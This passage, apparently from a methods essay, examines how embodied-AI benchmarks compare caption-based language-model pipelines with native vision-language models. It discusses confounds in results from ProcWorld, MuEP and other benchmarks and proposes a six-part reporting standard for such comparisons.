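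Keeping the tracks separate helps prevent a misleading comparison. On these 300 questions, GPT-4V scored 0.74 and GPT-4 with tools scored 0.71. GPT-4V scored 0.68 on the full test set, so a table that put that score next to the 0.71 would make the pipeline look better.

### Labelled baselines

OpenEQA lists language models with captions as a separate group of baselines, and several later benchmarks do the same. In EXPRESS-Bench, Jiang and colleagues separate blind language models, "Socratic" models (pipelines that convert visual observations to text), VLMs that receive several frames, exploring agents, and people.

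*S-EMBER* (2026), a test of memory for first-person video, explains the purpose of its groups. In the blind group, GPT-4o gets only the question and a time reference, which shows how far a model can get without the video. In the Socratic group, GPT-4o describes one frame for every five seconds of video, and a language model answers from the combined descriptions, which tests whether text can replace the video. But an event shorter than five seconds can fall between two frames, so a low score wouldn't prove that text itself was the problem.

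The Socratic baseline in *SAW-Bench*, by contrast, gives its captioner grids of 16 numbered frames, sampled at two per second, so each grid covers about eight seconds. A captioner can describe movement from such a grid, but not from a single frame. Two benchmarks can therefore use the same label for quite different converters.

Labels stop readers from mistaking a pipeline for a single model. But the groups often differ in language model and number of frames as well as form of input, so the gap between two groups doesn't measure the effect of captions.

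### ProcWorld and MuEP

A benchmark with several observation modes could measure that effect directly by running the same model in each mode. *ProcWorld* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers household tasks in a text world and in a visual simulator. Agents must explore homes of up to ten rooms, and in the hardest setting they can observe and reach only what is within 1.5 metres. The text gives object names, coordinates, states and containers. The images are panoramas with markers for the places the agent can go.

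Wang and colleagues also ran language models in the visual simulator, with text that a program generated from true depth and object outlines. *MuEP* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on ALFWorld, likewise offers text or images. The table gives ProcWorld's results for the largest Qwen models at 1.5 metres, and the best MuEP result for each mode in new rooms.

| Benchmark and model | Observation | Success rate |
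|---|---|---|
| ProcWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Images | 21.7% |
| ProcWorld, Qwen2.5-72B | True text, visual simulator | 19.7% |
| ProcWorld, Qwen2.5-72B | True text, text world | 27.2% |
| MuEP, MiniGPT-4 | Images | 25.4% |
| MuEP, OPT-6.7B | Text | 79.1% |

In ProcWorld's visual simulator, the VLM scored two points higher than a language model of the same size. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on images gives VLMs better spatial reasoning. But they didn't test the VLM on the text given to the language model, so its lead could come from the image input, its training or both.

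The two agents also seem to have had different numbers of attempts. The language model's 19.7% comes from runs with Reflexion, which has the agent review a failure and try again, up to five times. Wang and colleagues tested such methods only on language models, so the VLM apparently had one attempt per task. In the text world, Reflexion raised Qwen2.5-72B's success rate from 16.1% to 27.2%. With equal attempts, the VLM's lead would probably have been larger.

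The settings within the text mode mattered far more than the choice between text and images. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 88.7% of tasks when it could go straight to any object in the home, but on only 27.2% with a 1.5-metre limit. A leaderboard that labelled both results "text" would mislead readers by hiding the difference in settings.

The 12 language models still ranked in nearly the same order in the text world as in the visual simulator, with only three pairs of adjacent models swapping places. The text simulation also ran 7.8 times as fast. The best models had lower success rates in the visual simulator, where an agent can collide with things and some objects don't fit where it tries to put them.

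MuEP shows a much larger gap, 54 points in favour of text. Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to the text coming directly from the simulator's facts, while the VLMs have to extract similar information from images. RoboAgent's results on ALFWorld also favour text, but the size of MuEP's gap is a poor measure of the effect because none of MuEP's eight models was run with both text and images.

Li and colleagues also adapted the text agents' language models to the tasks, but for most of the VLMs, they froze the language model and trained only a small layer between it and the image encoder. The text agents therefore had more opportunity to learn typical plans. They also received a list of the furniture in the room, while the image agents' text input contained only the task and their past actions.

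Success rates varied widely among MuEP's text agents. LLaMA-2 succeeded on 38.8% of the tasks in new rooms, 40 percentage points below OPT, although both received the same kind of observations. LLaMA-2 often failed to write valid commands. At least 96% of the image agents' commands were valid, so formatting errors don't explain their low scores.

### Mixed rankings

A mixed ranking lists pipelines and native VLMs in the same table. *OmniCaptioner* (2025) does this for five visual benchmarks, none of them embodied. It reports that language models using its captions beat VLMs of similar size in mathematics, without extra training. Such a table can help someone choose a system, but the captioner has parameters too, so grouping systems by the size of the language model alone understates the pipeline's size.

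*VisuLogic* (2025), a test of visual puzzles, also evaluates language models on captions written by GPT-4o. It publishes the full caption prompt, which includes the question and the instruction "you do not need to answer this question directly", so the captions are task-aware. Its sample captions show that GPT-4o had trouble describing the puzzles accurately, so a language model's wrong answers don't necessarily reflect poor reasoning.

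Few embodied benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 seem to rank text-only reasoning models alongside VLMs. In the closest example, VisEscape, Lim and colleagues ran a DeepSeek reasoning model on InternVL captions, but they reported this comparison separately and kept their main ranking for VLMs. EXPRESS-Bench includes the text-only DeepSeek-V3, but it divides the models into labelled groups.

These embodied benchmarks name their captioners but differ in what else they disclose. Jiang and colleagues state that the captioner received the question. *S-EMBER* describes the frames that GPT-4o captioned but does not state whether GPT-4o also saw the question. *SAW-Bench* includes an example of the captioner's input. In VisEscape, the captioner's access to the task hardly matters because the instruction is always to escape the room.

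### A reporting standard

These cases suggest reporting six things with a pipeline's score. The first is the whole pipeline: the converter and its version, the frames it receives, any memory, and the planner. Native VLMs need a similar description, because the software around a model also affects its score. Wei and colleagues built an agent that keeps text records of what it has seen and checks the effect of each action. This software more than doubled Qwen3.8-27B's success rate in SCOPER, raising it by 18.8 points. If a pipeline had such software and the VLM it was compared with did not, the comparison would partly measure the software.

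The second is the caption prompt and the captions. The prompt shows what the captioner was supposed to include and whether it was told the task. The captions show what it left out or gave away. If the set of images is fixed, other researchers can also use the captions to test a new planner on identical text. Chen and colleagues made this possible by running every tool in advance and saving the results, which they planned to publish. In a closed loop, saved captions cover only the views that one planner reached, so researchers also need the same captioner.

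Third, designers should run the native VLM on the same text the text-only planner receives, whether that text is captions or comes from a simulator, such as ProcWorld's. This separates the effect of conversion from the difference between planners.

Fourth, each planner needs a blind run, without any observations, because a model can sometimes guess the right action from a short list. PCA-Bench's comparison doesn't include one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses to slow down without noticing the snow. When they counted only answers with correct perception, reasoning and action, average scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. GPT-4 might therefore have scored part of its 0.71 without the tools.

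The fifth item is a second captioner, because a designer can't safely judge captioners by size or reputation. In the embodied-AI part of *CaptionQA*, very short captions by InternVL3-78B lacked the answer to 94.1% of the questions, compared with 60.8% for the much smaller InternVL3-8B. A pipeline that used only the larger model under that prompt could make every planner look incapable.

Finally, designers should report the resources each system uses, including the number of model calls and attempts. In SCOPER, one scan of a room can return eight frames. An agent that used all 24 calls of a short task on such scans would need 192 captions, in addition to the planner's own calls. But a planner can reuse a caption at every later step, while a VLM may have to process the same image again. Either system could use fewer resources overall, and the success rate doesn't measure this.

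Cost also limits how much of this standard a designer can follow. Wang and colleagues spent about $500 on GPT-4o in ProcWorld, even though they restricted it to one method and one setting. Describing the pipeline and publishing its captions cost very little. For a designer who can afford only one extra set of runs, a blind run is probably the best choice, because without it readers can't tell whether a high score depends on the captions.

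### Ranking the pipeline as a system

A developer might reply that a pipeline is a legitimate system to rank. Someone who needs a working robot cares whether it completes its tasks, and combining a good captioner with a strong text-only planner is one way to build it. The native VLMs in MuEP also have parts (an image encoder and a language model with a trained layer between them), and it would be odd to exclude them for that reason.

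This reply answers the objection when the claim is about the whole system. For example, an entry called "GLM-5.3 with captions by GPT-6 Astra" could fairly appear beside a native VLM if both systems had the same task information and a similar budget, and the captioner used only sensors that the robot would have. PCA-Bench's traffic pipeline nearly meets these conditions because its tools work from photographs. The home pipeline doesn't, because its tools read the simulator's state, which a real robot can't do.

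The reply doesn't work if the entry lists only "GLM-5.3", or if someone uses the score as evidence of how well GLM-5.3 plans. The reply also doesn't help a developer decide what to improve. In the example with 14 cars, a ranking of systems would correctly count one wrong decision, but the developer would have to read the tool's output to find out that the positions were missing.
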